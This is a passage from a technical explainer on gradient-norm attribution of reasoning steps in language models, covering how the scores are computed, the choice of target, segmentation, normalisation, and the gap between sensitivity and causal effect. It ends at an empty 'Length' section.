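# Gradient-norm attribution of reasoning steps: how it is computed and whether it tracks what drives the answer

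## Reasoning chains, gradients and two meanings of "importance"

Gradient-norm attribution scores the intermediate steps that a language model produces before it answers a question. A step's score measures how steeply the model's loss on the final answer changes when the vectors representing that step change slightly. The method comes from the study of image and text classifiers, and researchers now apply it to models that reason at length, largely because it takes little compute. A high score may mean that the step produced the answer or only that the answer is sensitive to the step, and the two are easy to confuse.

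### How a model produces a chain

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A reasoning model produces many tokens before it gives an answer. Suppose a user asks how many pens Tom has left if he owns three boxes of four and gives two pens away. The model may generate "Three boxes of four make 12 pens. Giving away 2 leaves 10." and then the answer, "10". The text between the question and the answer is the reasoning chain, and each of its two sentences is a step. Real chains are far longer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens across 20 chains from an open reasoning model on hard mathematics problems.

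Each token enters the model as an embedding, a vector of often several thousand numbers that the model looks up for that token, so "12" has the same embedding wherever it occurs. The vector then passes through a series of layers, 48 of them in the model that Bogdan and colleagues studied. Each layer recomputes the vector at each position and mixes in information from earlier positions. The recomputed vector is called a hidden state. After some layers, the hidden state at "12" can encode that 12 is the number of pens. The hidden states of a step depend only on that step and the text before it. A step's representation may therefore mean the embeddings of its tokens or their hidden states at some layer, and anyone who computes a score has to choose which to use.

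The loss on the answer measures how badly the model predicts it, and equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer. If the answer is "10", the loss is 0.22 when the model gives it probability 0.8 and 0.92 when the probability is 0.4.

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input to a calculation. For f = 3x + 4y the gradient is (3, 4), so raising x by 0.01 raises f by 0.03, and raising y by the same amount raises f by 0.04. The norm of the gradient is its length as an arrow, here √(3² + 4²) = 5. A nudge of length 0.01 to x and y together can raise f by at most 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. It raises f that much only when it points along the gradient, and a nudge at right angles to the gradient leaves f unchanged.

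A neural network is nonlinear, so its gradient describes it well only near the point where the gradient is computed: f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ, for small δ. The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) starts from this approximation and uses the norm of the gradient with respect to a word's embedding as one possible score for the word. For a reasoning chain, f is the loss on the answer and the inputs are the numbers in a step's representation. If a step has 20 tokens with 4,000 numbers each, the gradient has 80,000 components, and the norm reduces them to a single number.

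### Cutting a chain into steps

Ordinary text has no agreed markers for where one reasoning step ends, so researchers set the boundaries themselves. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping reasoning chains early, lists the usual methods: splitting the text by token, sentence or paragraph, prompting the model to insert special markers, or asking a model to divide the finished text. It finds no consensus in the literature on what a reasoning step is.

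Bogdan and colleagues argue for splitting chains into sentences, which are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several steps. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) splits chains at sentence endings and blank lines. Its chains average between 68 and 191 steps, depending on the model and dataset, and some steps have very little content ("Let's analyze.").

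The most common way to split reasoning into steps is to cut at blank lines alone. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes this as a practical default but notes that direct validation of any cutting rule remains limited. Models also use line breaks for layout, so a blank line can fall in the middle of a piece of code, a derivation or a list of cases. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) therefore cuts at a blank line only if sentence-ending punctuation comes before it. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) instead merges fragments according to their opening words. These words differ between model families. "So" and "but" are frequent in all of them, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS models also often open a step with "need".

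Splitting at transition words gives coarser pieces. Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, split chains where a blank line precedes a phrase such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "However", which yields about 22 segments per chain. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a similar list, merges fragments shorter than 100 characters, and reports 91.5% agreement with boundaries drawn by GPT-5 Mini on one model's chains. This agreement is between two ways of splitting the text, so it isn't evidence that either one matches units of the model's own computation.

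How the chain is divided into steps affects which step ranks highest. Suppose two neighbouring sentences have gradient norms of 3 and 4, and a third sentence elsewhere has a norm of 4.5. Scored by sentence, the third ranks first. If the first two form one paragraph, their joint gradient has norm √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the paragraph outranks the third sentence, although the model and the text are unchanged. Wang and colleagues saw a practical effect of this when they used attribution scores to select segments for training a small model. They repeated the work with a broader keyword list from earlier research, which includes a plain "But" and fillers such as "Hmm". The number of segments per chain rose from 22.5 to 33.5, and the trained model's accuracy rose from 46.9% to 51.5% when it always took the most probable token. When it sampled its tokens, accuracy barely changed (51.7% against 51.5%).

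Experiments that delete parts of an input have the same weakness. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) covered parts of a photograph with grey squares and found that the size of the square strongly influenced which regions appeared to matter. Only latent reasoning avoids this problem, because each intermediate step is a single hidden vector that the model feeds back into itself.

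### Sensitivity and causal effect

In the pens example, the step "Three boxes of four make 12 pens." can be important in two senses. The first is sensitivity, which is how fast the loss on "10" changes when the sentence's vectors shift by a tiny amount and everything else stays fixed. The gradient measures this. The shifted vectors generally don't correspond to any word, so the shift is a mathematical probe rather than an edit of the text. The second is causal effect, which is how the answer would differ if the sentence were removed or replaced with another. The next sentence already contains the number 10, so a model could well answer correctly without this step, whatever its gradient.

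Sensitivity to a small change and the effect of removal can rank inputs differently even when the gradient is exact. Ancona and colleagues, who speak of local and global attribution, give an example in which a forecast of future capital depends on two investments through C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so an extra unit of money raises the forecast far more in the second. But if the investor holds 20,000 in the first and 500 in the second, removing the first lowers the forecast by 21,000, while removing the second lowers it by 5,000. The gradient describes this linear model without error, yet the rankings are opposite because the gradient measures the effect of the next unit of money, while removal measures the effect of all the money already invested.

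Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, make the same distinction in language processing: a model can be sensitive to a word that was not important for a given prediction. They reserve "saliency" for a word's marginal effect and call the gradient "sensitivity". Most other authors call the gradient "saliency", so readers can't tell from the term alone which quantity a paper reports.

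Recent work still moves from one meaning of "importance" to the other. *GradCuit* (2026), a method that adjusts latent vectors while a model is answering, measured the norm of each generated token's gradient with respect to those vectors in a small Llama model. Connectors such as "because" and "therefore" had the highest norms on three benchmarks. The paper accurately calls this first-order sensitivity, but then concludes that the latent vectors mainly influence how the model connects and advances its reasoning. That conclusion is about effects, which gradients alone do not establish.

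Most reasons for scoring steps require knowing their causal importance. A developer who reads a chain to check how a model reached its answer learns little if the answer never depended on the steps. Nikankin and colleagues give this as a reason to identify the important steps, and *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) cites transparency and safety. Shortening chains to save computation also depends on causal importance, since it requires knowing how removing a step affects the answer.

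Choosing training data is a less demanding use of a score, because a score that picks out good training text is useful whatever it measures. Wang and colleagues trained models only on the segments that their scores selected. They report relative accuracy gains of up to 4.7% and outputs up to 18% shorter, compared with training on whole chains. Such gains are weak evidence that the selected segments had caused the answers.

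People compute sensitivity anyway because measuring causal effects takes a lot of computation. Bogdan and colleagues estimate a sentence's effect by generating 100 continuations with the sentence in place and comparing their final answers with those of continuations in which a different sentence replaces it. At that rate, a chain of 144 sentences requires more than 14,000 continuations. Erasing inputs one at a time takes less computation, but it still requires n + 1 forward passes for n inputs, as Bastings and Filippova note, and the method of Wei and colleagues also needs more passes as the number of units grows. A gradient gives the slopes for all steps with one forward pass and one backward pass, however many steps there are. Computing it requires access to the model's weights, which outside researchers lack for most commercial systems. Ancona and colleagues also note that the results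 of backward-pass methods are hard to relate to any actual change in the output.

### From sentiment classifiers to chain-of-thought prompts

Gradient saliency came to language from computer vision, where researchers had used it to find the pixels behind a classification. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015, published at a conference in 2016) applied it to three recurrent networks that classified sentences as positive or negative. For "I hate the movie", all three had their largest gradients at "hate". For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network's large gradients were all in the second clause, and the first clause had almost none. Yet the network classified the whole sentence as very negative and the second clause alone as positive with high confidence, so the first clause had decided the classification despite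 its small gradients. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives are a rough approximation that may not work in highly nonlinear cases.

The method spread regardless. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) presents it as a way to find the words that need the least change to alter the output most, and *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) describes the plain gradient as the most basic and most widely used saliency method.

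Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, applied gradient-based attribution to chain-of-thought prompting, which means showing a model worked examples with explanations so that it produces an explanation before answering. They tested three models of 1.5 to 6 billion parameters on 50 questions from each of four datasets, covering film-review sentiment, coin flips, school mathematics and common sense. Each prompt included eight examples, either with explanations or with answers only. They marked by hand the words in each question that a person would consider relevant, and computed gradients of the model's output for the first token of the answer with respect to each earlier token. From these gradients they calculated four kinds of score, two of them based on a gradient's norm.

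Wu and colleagues expected explanations to raise the scores of the relevant words. In the largest model, GPT-J, the scores fell on every dataset and by every method, even on film reviews, the one dataset where explanations clearly helped (32 correct answers out of 50, against 25). They suggest "dilution", meaning that the gradient spreads over more tokens because prompts with explanations are longer. They did not test this, but the possibility is a reason not to compare raw scores between texts of different lengths.

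The scores did become steadier with explanations. When Wu and colleagues reworded the questions, the scores of the relevant words changed much less than without explanations, except in GPT-Neo on the coin-flip questions. When they ran the same question 20 times with random sampling, the scores also clustered more tightly. They take this as a hint that explanations make a model treat the question more consistently. Part of the effect may be arithmetic, though, since smaller scores also have smaller absolute spreads.

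This early work used models that had not been trained to reason. GPT-J solved two of the 50 mathematics problems with explanations and one without, so most of its mathematics scores concern wrong answers. The four kinds of score also gave markedly different values. The analysis concerned words in the question, and no experiment removed or changed any part of the explanation. By 2026, Nikankin and colleagues were computing gradient norms for the reasoning steps themselves, in chains of up to 8,000 tokens from models built to reason.

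## Computing the score from the answer back to each step

Computing a gradient-norm score requires a finished text that joins the question, the reasoning chain and the answer in that order. The model processes this text without generating anything and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, which is called teacher forcing. The probabilities of the answer's tokens determine the loss, and a backward pass computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the vectors at every position. *Inseq* (2023), a toolkit for attributing generated text, can skip generation and attribute the tokens of a text the user supplies.

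### The algorithm and its cost

Let x₁, x₂, … be the tokens of the whole text, and let E_k be a matrix with one row for each token of step k, containing that token's embedding. With the loss on the answer as target, the score is

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}), summed over the positions t of the answer

score(k) = ‖∂L/∂E_k‖_F

The Frobenius norm, ‖·‖_F, is the square root of the sum of the squares of all entries in a matrix. It treats the gradient of a whole step as one long vector and takes its length. In pseudocode:

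```
x = question + chain + answer          # fixed text
E = embed(x)                           # one vector per position
track gradients for E only, not for the weights
logp = log_softmax(model(E))           # forward pass
L = 0
for t in answer positions:
    L = L - logp[t-1, x[t]]            # output at t-1 predicts token t
G = gradient of L with respect to E    # backward pass
for k in steps:
    score[k] = sqrt(sum of G[t, d]^2 over tokens t in step k, all d)
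```

The index is t − 1 because the model's output at each position predicts the next token. The gradient must be taken with respect to the copy of the embedding at each position, not the model's embedding table. The table has one row per token, so if "12" appears in four steps, the gradient for its row adds up the slopes from every occurrence.

The score also depends on where the answer appears. A reasoning model often closes with a summary that repeats its derivation, and if the answer follows the summary, the gradient may be concentrated on the summary. Nikankin and colleagues avoid this when testing whether a set of steps leads to the right answer by adding a phrase directly after the steps ("So the answer is", followed by the opening of a box) and letting the model complete it. The same phrase works for computing a gradient.

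Computing the score takes one forward and one backward pass. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) computes a gradient norm for every input token this way. For one example on a workstation graphics card, with gradients for the weights switched off, the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass 0.027 seconds. One backward pass is enough because the target is a single number. Computing the slopes of the model's whole final hidden state would take one backward pass for each of its components, which means thousands in a large model.

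Memory is usually the tighter limit, since the backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass. If a model with 48 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers reads 8,000 tokens at two bytes per number, storing one vector per position and layer takes about 3.9 gigabytes, and each layer produces several such vectors. Storing the attention weights would take far more, because each attention head has one weight for every pair of positions. That is 128 megabytes per head, or almost 250 gigabytes for 40 heads in each of 48 layers.

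To save memory, software avoids storing the attention weights and other intermediate results. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual ways of doing this for a related method. The software rebuilds the attention weights in small blocks during the backward pass and recomputes the other intermediate results one layer at a time. The extra memory then grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the arithmetic in the attention layers still grows with the square of the length.

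### A chain of two steps

A model small enough to compute by hand has two steps, each with a single vector, h₁ = (1, 0) and h₂ = (0, 0.5). The model mixes them with fixed attention weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and compares the mixture with a vector w = (3, 4). The result is a margin, the lead of the correct answer over its only rival:

m = w · (0.2 h₁ + 0.8 h₂) = 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2

The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)) = 0.105, which corresponds to a probability of 0.90 for the correct answer. Its slope with respect to m is −1/(1 + e^m) = −0.0998. By the chain rule, the gradient is −0.0998 × 0.2 × w for the first step and −0.0998 × 0.8 × w for the second. Since w has length 5, the norms are about 0.10 and 0.40.

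Setting h₁ to zero lowers the margin by 0.6, and setting h₂ to zero lowers it by 1.6. The gradient norm and the effect of zeroing both rank the second step higher, but its norm is 4 times the first step's, while its effect is 2.7 times as large. The ratios differ because h₁ and h₂ enter the norms only through the factor 0.0998, which both steps share. The norms therefore differ only in how heavily the model weights each position, whereas the effect of zeroing a step also depends on its vector's dot product with w (3 for the first step, 2 for the second). If h₁ were (3, 0), zeroing the first step would lower the margin by 1.8, more than the second step's 1.6, but its norm would still be a quarter of the second step's.

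### Choosing the target

The first choice is whether to compute the loss on the model's own answer or on the correct one, which differ only when the model is wrong. In that case, the loss on its own answer shows which steps the error is sensitive to, which helps in tracing the error. The loss on the correct answer fits other purposes, such as that of Wang and colleagues, who differentiate the prediction of the correct answer to find segments that help a model reach it. With only two possible answers, the choice rescales all the scores equally and leaves the ranking of the steps unchanged. For example, if the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1, the norms for the correct answer are nine times those for the wrong one. With many possible answers, the ranking can change.

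The second decision is which function of the answer's probability to differentiate. The loss and the log-probability differ only in sign, so their norms are equal. In the two-step example, the other options change the size of the scores:

| Target | Slope per unit of margin | Norm, step 1 | Norm, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, −log p | −0.100 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Log-probability, log p | 0.100 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
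| Probability, p | 0.090 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Margin, m | 1 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

For an answer of one token, the loss and the probability always rank the steps identically, because the gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p. This holds only for a gradient taken at a single point. Integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, can rank the steps differently for the two targets, because p changes along the path and no longer acts as a common factor. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, counts the choice between logit, probability, loss and log-likelihood among the things that an attribution claim has to specify. (Logits are the raw scores that a model computes for all tokens before it converts them into probabilities.)

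A drawback of the loss is that its gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) derives this for a related problem, finding the training examples behind a prediction, and the derivation also applies here. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit of the right token is −(1 − p), so at p = 0.99 it is only −0.01. Suppose both vectors in the two-step example are three times as long. Each step then contributes three times as much to the margin, which rises to 6.6, and p rises to 0.9986. The norms for the loss fall to 0.0014 and 0.0054, less than a seventieth of their previous values, while the norms for the margin stay at 1 and 4. A chain that ends by stating its answer tends to leave the model this confident, and the loss gradients can then be so small that rounding errors matter.

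The same paper proposes the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), as a target whose gradient does not shrink toward zero as p approaches 1. This gradient equals the gradient of log p multiplied by 1 / (1 − p). For a one-token answer, that factor is the same for every step, so the steps rank the same as they do under log p.

Another way to keep the signal is to take the margin over one named rival. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) introduced this for language models. It subtracts the model's output for a "foil" token from its output for the actual token and takes the norm of the gradient of the difference. It uses the sum of absolute values (the L1 norm), whereas the formula above uses the root of the sum of squares. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses both norms. *Contrastive Attribution in the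 Wild* (2026) applies a margin to mistakes on realistic benchmarks, comparing the wrong token that the model produced with a plausible alternative. The subtraction removes whatever raises both tokens equally, such as the fact that the answer has to be a number. However, someone has to choose the rival. If the model wrote 10 and the correct answer is 12, then 12 is the obvious choice. A correct answer may have no natural rival, and the log-odds against all other tokens are then the safer target.

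The logit of the answer token alone is a popular target because it is simple and its gradient does not fade. However, it rises when all logits rise equally, even though the probabilities stay the same. Liu and colleagues compared it with two targets that do not depend on a particular token: the direction in which the predicted distribution changes fastest, and the length of the final hidden state, which controls how sharply the distribution peaks. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens of a text with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the true next word fell. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, on passages whose last word depends on distant context, the average fall was 1.68 with the logit as target and 1.86 with the length of the hidden state. In other models the difference was often only a few hundredths. The tests used single-word predictions in ordinary passages and translations, so they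 provide little evidence about long reasoning chains.

When an answer has several tokens, the usual target is the sum of their log-probabilities, whose gradient still takes only one backward pass. By contrast, the compute needed by *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which also uses second derivatives, grows roughly in proportion to the number of target tokens. Uncertain tokens dominate the gradient of the sum because each token's contribution carries the factor 1 − p. This helps when the certain tokens are only brackets and formatting, but does harm when the model is certain of the digits and unsure whether to write a space. Nikankin and colleagues also point out that a target built on token probabilities covers only one way of writing the answer, even though −10 ≤ x ≤ 1 and x ∈ [−10, 1] describe the same interval.

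### Embeddings or hidden states

Input embeddings are the more common choice for written chains, and both Nikankin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use them. An embedding contains nothing from the rest of the text, so a score computed from it belongs to that step's own words. Embeddings also come before the first layer, so the gradient includes every route from the token to the answer. The disadvantage is that the gradient has to pass through every layer, and each one is nonlinear.

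Hidden states at a middle layer are closer to what the model has worked out, but they also contain information that attention has brought in from the question and earlier steps. A large gradient at step 5 may therefore reflect information that step 5 only passes on from step 2.

A gradient taken at a higher layer covers fewer of the routes from a step to the answer. Later positions read a step's states at every layer, so if they have already copied its content at layer 10, a gradient taken at layer 30 does not include that route. At the output of the last layer, the gradient for every step is exactly zero, because no later position reads those states. A score from a single layer measures how sensitive the answer is to what later positions still read from the step above that layer. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* attributes its target to the embeddings and to the hidden states across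 layers, which shows how the scores change with layer. For a user who wants one number per step, a score from the embeddings is easier to explain. The choice between embeddings and hidden states hardly arises in latent reasoning, where each step is already a hidden vector.

### Which routes the gradient follows

The backward pass starts at the positions that predict the answer and works down through the layers, spreading to earlier positions at each attention layer. The output of attention at one position is a weighted average of value vectors from that position and earlier ones, so a step can change the output through its values or through the weights they receive. Ordinary backpropagation includes both routes. As Liang and colleagues show, it multiplies the incoming slope by the attention weights to get the slope for the values, and by the values to get the slope for the weights. The two-step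 example has only the first route because its weights are constants. Some recent models replace part of their attention with a memory that they update token by token, and the gradient then runs back through every update.

The gradient for an early step also includes the step's indirect effect on the answer through later steps. In the pens example, a small change to the embeddings of "Three boxes of four make 12 pens." changes the hidden states of the next sentence, "Giving away 2 leaves 10.", which in turn affect the answer.

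Under teacher forcing, however, the tokens of the second sentence stay fixed. The model wrote "10" there because the first sentence had given 12, but "10" remains in the text whatever happens to the first sentence. Even without teacher forcing, ordinary backpropagation could not pass through the choice of token. If the model always picks the most probable token, a tiny shift in the probabilities almost never changes the choice, so its slope is zero nearly everywhere and undefined where two tokens tie. If the model samples at random, the drawn token is also a discrete outcome with no slope. Policy gradients, a technique from reinforcement learning, avoid this problem by using the probabilities of sampled tokens, but they need many samples.

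In the two-step example, suppose that without the first step the model would have written a mistaken second step with h₂ = (0, −0.5). If we remove the first step but keep the original second step, the margin falls from 2.2 to 1.6 and the answer stays the same. If we let the model write a new second step, the margin falls to 0.8 × (−2) = −1.6 and the answer changes. The correct answer therefore depends on the first step, even though that step has the smaller gradient norm.

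Wang and colleagues chose gradients partly because they argue that leaving out one segment underestimates segments with an indirect role, such as understanding the problem, since the answer barely changes while the later text stays intact. They say integrated gradients capture both direct and indirect influence. That is true of influence through hidden states, but a deletion test on fixed text captures this influence too, because the model recomputes all later hidden states once the segment is gone. Both methods keep the later text fixed. Integrated gradients may still have a separate advantage where a later segment repeats an earlier one, because they bring in all the segments gradually and together.

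Wei and colleagues acknowledge this restriction, calling effects within one fixed chain "local" and distinguishing them from effects on the range of chains a model might have written, which only resampling can measure. They consider the local question the right one for explaining a particular text a user is reading.

Nguyen describes how people misread the scores when they forget that the text is held fixed. When an open model answered 120 factual questions, the tokens it had already generated received 29% of the attribution for the next token, and the question received 25%. Concluding that the question mattered little is what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy, because the question also shaped the generated tokens. Similarly, if an early reasoning step scores low and a later step that restates its result scores high, the model may still have needed the early step.

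### From one step to another

One remedy is to score the influence of steps on each other as well as on the answer. Nikankin and colleagues compute the influence of step s_i on a later step s_j as

I(s_i, s_j) = ‖ ∂(Σ P_t) / ∂E_i ‖_F, with the sum over the tokens t of s_j

where P_t is the probability that the model gives to token t, and E_i contains the input embeddings of s_i. The formula has the same form as the basic score, but the target is now the text of a later step. It measures how much the probability of what the model went on to write depends on what it had written before, which is part of what the gradient from the answer leaves out. Only part, because the formula covers the tokens actually written and gives no information about what the model would have written in their place.

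The target is a sum of probabilities rather than log-probabilities. The slope of a probability with respect to the token's own logit is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1, so tokens of middling probability count most. With log-probabilities, the unlikely tokens would count most. A sum also tends to grow with the number of tokens in the step. Wei and colleagues, who fill a similar matrix by deleting steps, use the mean log-probability instead.

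The values form a matrix with one row per target step and one column per earlier step. Half of the matrix is empty because a step cannot influence the steps before it, and Nikankin and colleagues set each step's influence on itself to zero. They analyse a chain only up to the point where the model can already answer correctly, which is about 60 steps in for GPT-OSS-20B on one set of competition problems. Each row takes one backward pass, so the matrix takes about 60, compared with one for the basic score.

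They then work backwards to find the steps that feed the answer directly or indirectly. The procedure starts with the last step of the shortened chain and goes through its row from the largest influence down, adding steps until their combined share of the row's total reaches a threshold. It does the same for each step that it has added. Take a chain of four steps with these influences:

| Influence on | from s₁ | from s₂ | from s₃ |
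|---|---|---|---|
| s₂ | 5 | | |
| s₃ | 6 | 2 | |
| s₄ | 1 | 2 | 7 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the procedure adds only s₃ from the row for s₄, where it accounts for 7 of 10, and then only s₁ from the row for s₃, where it accounts for 6 of 8. It therefore keeps s₁ and drops s₂, even though s₂ has twice the direct share in s₄ (2 of 10, compared with 1 of 10 for s₁). With a threshold of 0.8, all four steps remain. Nikankin and colleagues try thresholds from 0.1 upwards and stop at the first one whose selection still leads the model to the correct answer and remains a plausible text. They start their removal experiment from that selection.

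The procedure has two weaknesses. It never uses the answer as a target, so it relies on the last step being the right place to start. It also uses only the relative sizes of the values in each row, so a step whose wording hardly depended on anything earlier still brings in the earlier steps with the largest values, just as a step with strong dependencies does.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, keep track of amounts instead. They start from any attribution method, set negative values to zero and scale each row to sum to 1. They then multiply the shares along each path and add up the paths. The formula A(I − A)⁻¹ computes this sum, where A is the matrix of shares and I is the identity matrix. In the example, s₂ has a total share in s₄ of 0.375, made up of 0.2 directly and 0.7 × 0.25 through s₃. The total for s₁ is 1, because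 the table leaves out the question and every path ends at s₁. Since the scaling attributes all of a row's influence to earlier text, influence collects at the beginning. This is useful for tracing outputs to the prompt, which is Walker and Ewetz's aim, and their scores for prompt sentences did better on tests of faithfulness than scores based on direct influence alone. It would favour early steps if used to rank the steps of a chain. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses the same kind of matrix for models that reason about images, where evidence in a picture can reach the answer directly or through the reasoning text.

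### Gradients with respect to the weights

Some papers on reasoning compute "step gradients" with respect to the model's weights. These measure how a loss changes when the weights shift, as they do in training, while the text stays fixed, whereas a representation gradient keeps the model fixed and measures how the answer's loss changes when a step's vectors shift. In the two-step example, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is −0.0998 × (0.2, 0.4), a single vector for the whole chain. To get a weight gradient for each step, researchers have to compute a separate loss for each step, which measures how badly the model predicts that step's tokens.

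*GRACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such gradients to select training data. A small training update on step k moves the model's weights from θ to θ − η∇L_k, where L_k is the loss on the step and η is a small learning rate. To a first approximation, this changes the loss on the answer, L_answer, by −η⟨∇L_k, ∇L_answer⟩. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the step also lowers the loss on the answer. GRACE therefore scores a step by the cosine of the angle between them, which ignores their lengths, combined with a second cosine that compares the step with the ones before it.

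Computing each step's exact weight gradient would require a separate backward pass over billions of weights. GRACE instead uses a vector that takes little computation beyond the forward pass. At each token, it takes the difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual token, and maps it back to the last hidden layer. It then averages these vectors over a step to approximate the direction of the step's gradient. A small vision-language model trained on the best-scoring 20% of a large mathematics collection reached 108.8% of its average performance after training on everything. A random 20% reached 101.4%, and the best competing method reached 102.6%. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) followed gradients during fine-tuning in *Revealing Procedural Reasoning Structures in Chain-of-Thought Training via Span-Level Gradient Organization*. They found that the gradients of single tokens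 were noisy, while those of longer reasoning spans pointed in similar directions across examples.

A step can have a small gradient of one kind and a large gradient of the other. If the model predicts every token of "Three boxes of four make 12 pens." with near certainty, the sentence has almost no loss, and training on it would hardly change the weights. The answer may still be highly sensitive to the number 12 in that sentence.

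## Making scores comparable between steps and between chains

A gradient norm of 0.4 means little on its own, because it depends on the model's confidence, the number of tokens in the step and the magnitude of the model's vectors at the chosen layer, as well as on how sensitive the answer is to the step. These other factors have little effect on rankings of equal-length steps within one chain, but they distort comparisons between steps of different lengths, between chains and between models.

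A simple correction is the within-chain share, which divides a step's score by the sum of the scores in its chain of n steps:

share(k) = score(k) / (score(1) + … + score(n))

Dividing each step's score by the sum of the scores in its chain gives shares that add up to 1. This cancels any factor that multiplies every step's score equally, but not factors that differ between steps.

### Confidence

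For any answer with two options, the loss is L = log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, as in the two-step example. Since p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)),

dL/dm = −e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−m)) = −(1 − p)

∇L = −(1 − p) ∇m

Each step's norm for the loss is therefore (1 − p) times its norm for the margin. Suppose a step in each of two chains has a margin gradient of norm 5. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 after the first chain and 0.999 after the second, the norms for the loss are 0.5 and 0.005, a hundredfold difference even though the margin is equally sensitive to both steps.

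The factor is unhelpful for some purposes and informative for others. If a disturbance lowers the margin by 1, p falls from 0.9 to 0.77 in the first chain but only from 0.999 to 0.997 in the second. The loss gradient correctly shows that the second answer is harder to disturb, but not whether this is because the model doesn't use the step or because it has more than enough evidence for the answer.

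With the probability as target, the factor is p(1 − p) instead, which *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) derives for the answer's own logit. At p = 0.01, the factor is 0.99 for the loss but about 0.01 for the probability. Failed chains, after which the model assigns the answer a low probability, therefore have the largest raw loss gradients but small raw probability gradients.

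Averages of raw norms have the same problem. If two chains of two steps have norms of (0.3, 0.1) and (0.001, 0.003), the average for the first step is about three times the average for the second, because the chain with the larger gradients dominates both averages. Dividing each norm by its chain's total gives shares of (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), which average to 0.5 for both steps.

*GradCuit* averaged raw norms over tokens and examples, so uncertainty may explain part of its high scores for connectors. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) associates uncertain tokens with points in the reasoning where several continuations are plausible, and connectors often appear at such points. If the norms in *GradCuit* come from log-probabilities, a low probability would raise a connector's norm even when the latent vectors affect all tokens equally.

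### When the confidence factor does not cancel

With two options and a one-token answer, 1 − p multiplies every step's score, so it cancels in the shares. With more options, the loss depends on a separate margin over each rival, and its slope with respect to each margin is minus that rival's probability. The shares can therefore change with how the remaining probability is split among the rivals, even if p stays the same. Suppose the model gives the answer "10" a probability of 0.9, and the rivals are "12" and "14". One step affects only the margin over "12", another affects only the margin over "14", and both margin gradients have norm 1. If the rivals have probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1. If both have a probability of 0.05, the shares are equal.

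For a single token, the shares are the same as those for the log-odds. The gradient of the log-odds is an average of the margin gradients weighted by p_i / (1 − p), where p_i is the probability of rival i. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* proves that the length of this gradient with respect to the logits is always between 1 and √2. The way the remaining probability is split among rivals can therefore change the gradient's length at the logits only modestly, although it can still change which steps score highest. Using a margin over one named rival avoids this dependence on the split.

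An answer with several tokens has a different problem, because each token contributes its own factor. Suppose one step affects only the first token of the answer, another affects only the second, and the two tokens are equally sensitive to their steps. If both tokens have a probability of 0.9, the steps get equal shares. If the first token stays at 0.9 but the second has a probability of 0.999, the shares become 0.99 and 0.01. Dividing by the total can't undo this, because the two steps' scores are multiplied by different factors.

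Summing the log-odds of the answer's tokens, instead of their log-probabilities, removes the factor from each token before the sum. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* shows how much this can matter in a search for the training documents behind a prediction. With the ordinary loss, a document that taught the model the relevant rule ranked 1,499th out of 1,500, because the names of items scored highest within it. With log-odds, the words that stated the outcome scored highest, and the document rose to 12th place. That experiment used gradients with respect to the model's weights, so it shows the effect of the factor but not how much log-odds would help with reasoning steps. Log-odds also give full weight to brackets and other formatting that the model predicts with certainty, so such tokens are best left out of the target.

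The raw logit of the answer also avoids the factor, but its gradient can be misleading. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows this with an image classifier. A small modification made all the classifier's logits depend strongly on one corner of the image without changing its output probabilities. Heatmaps based on the logits then highlighted that corner regardless of what the image showed, while heatmaps based on the probabilities stayed the same.

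### Length

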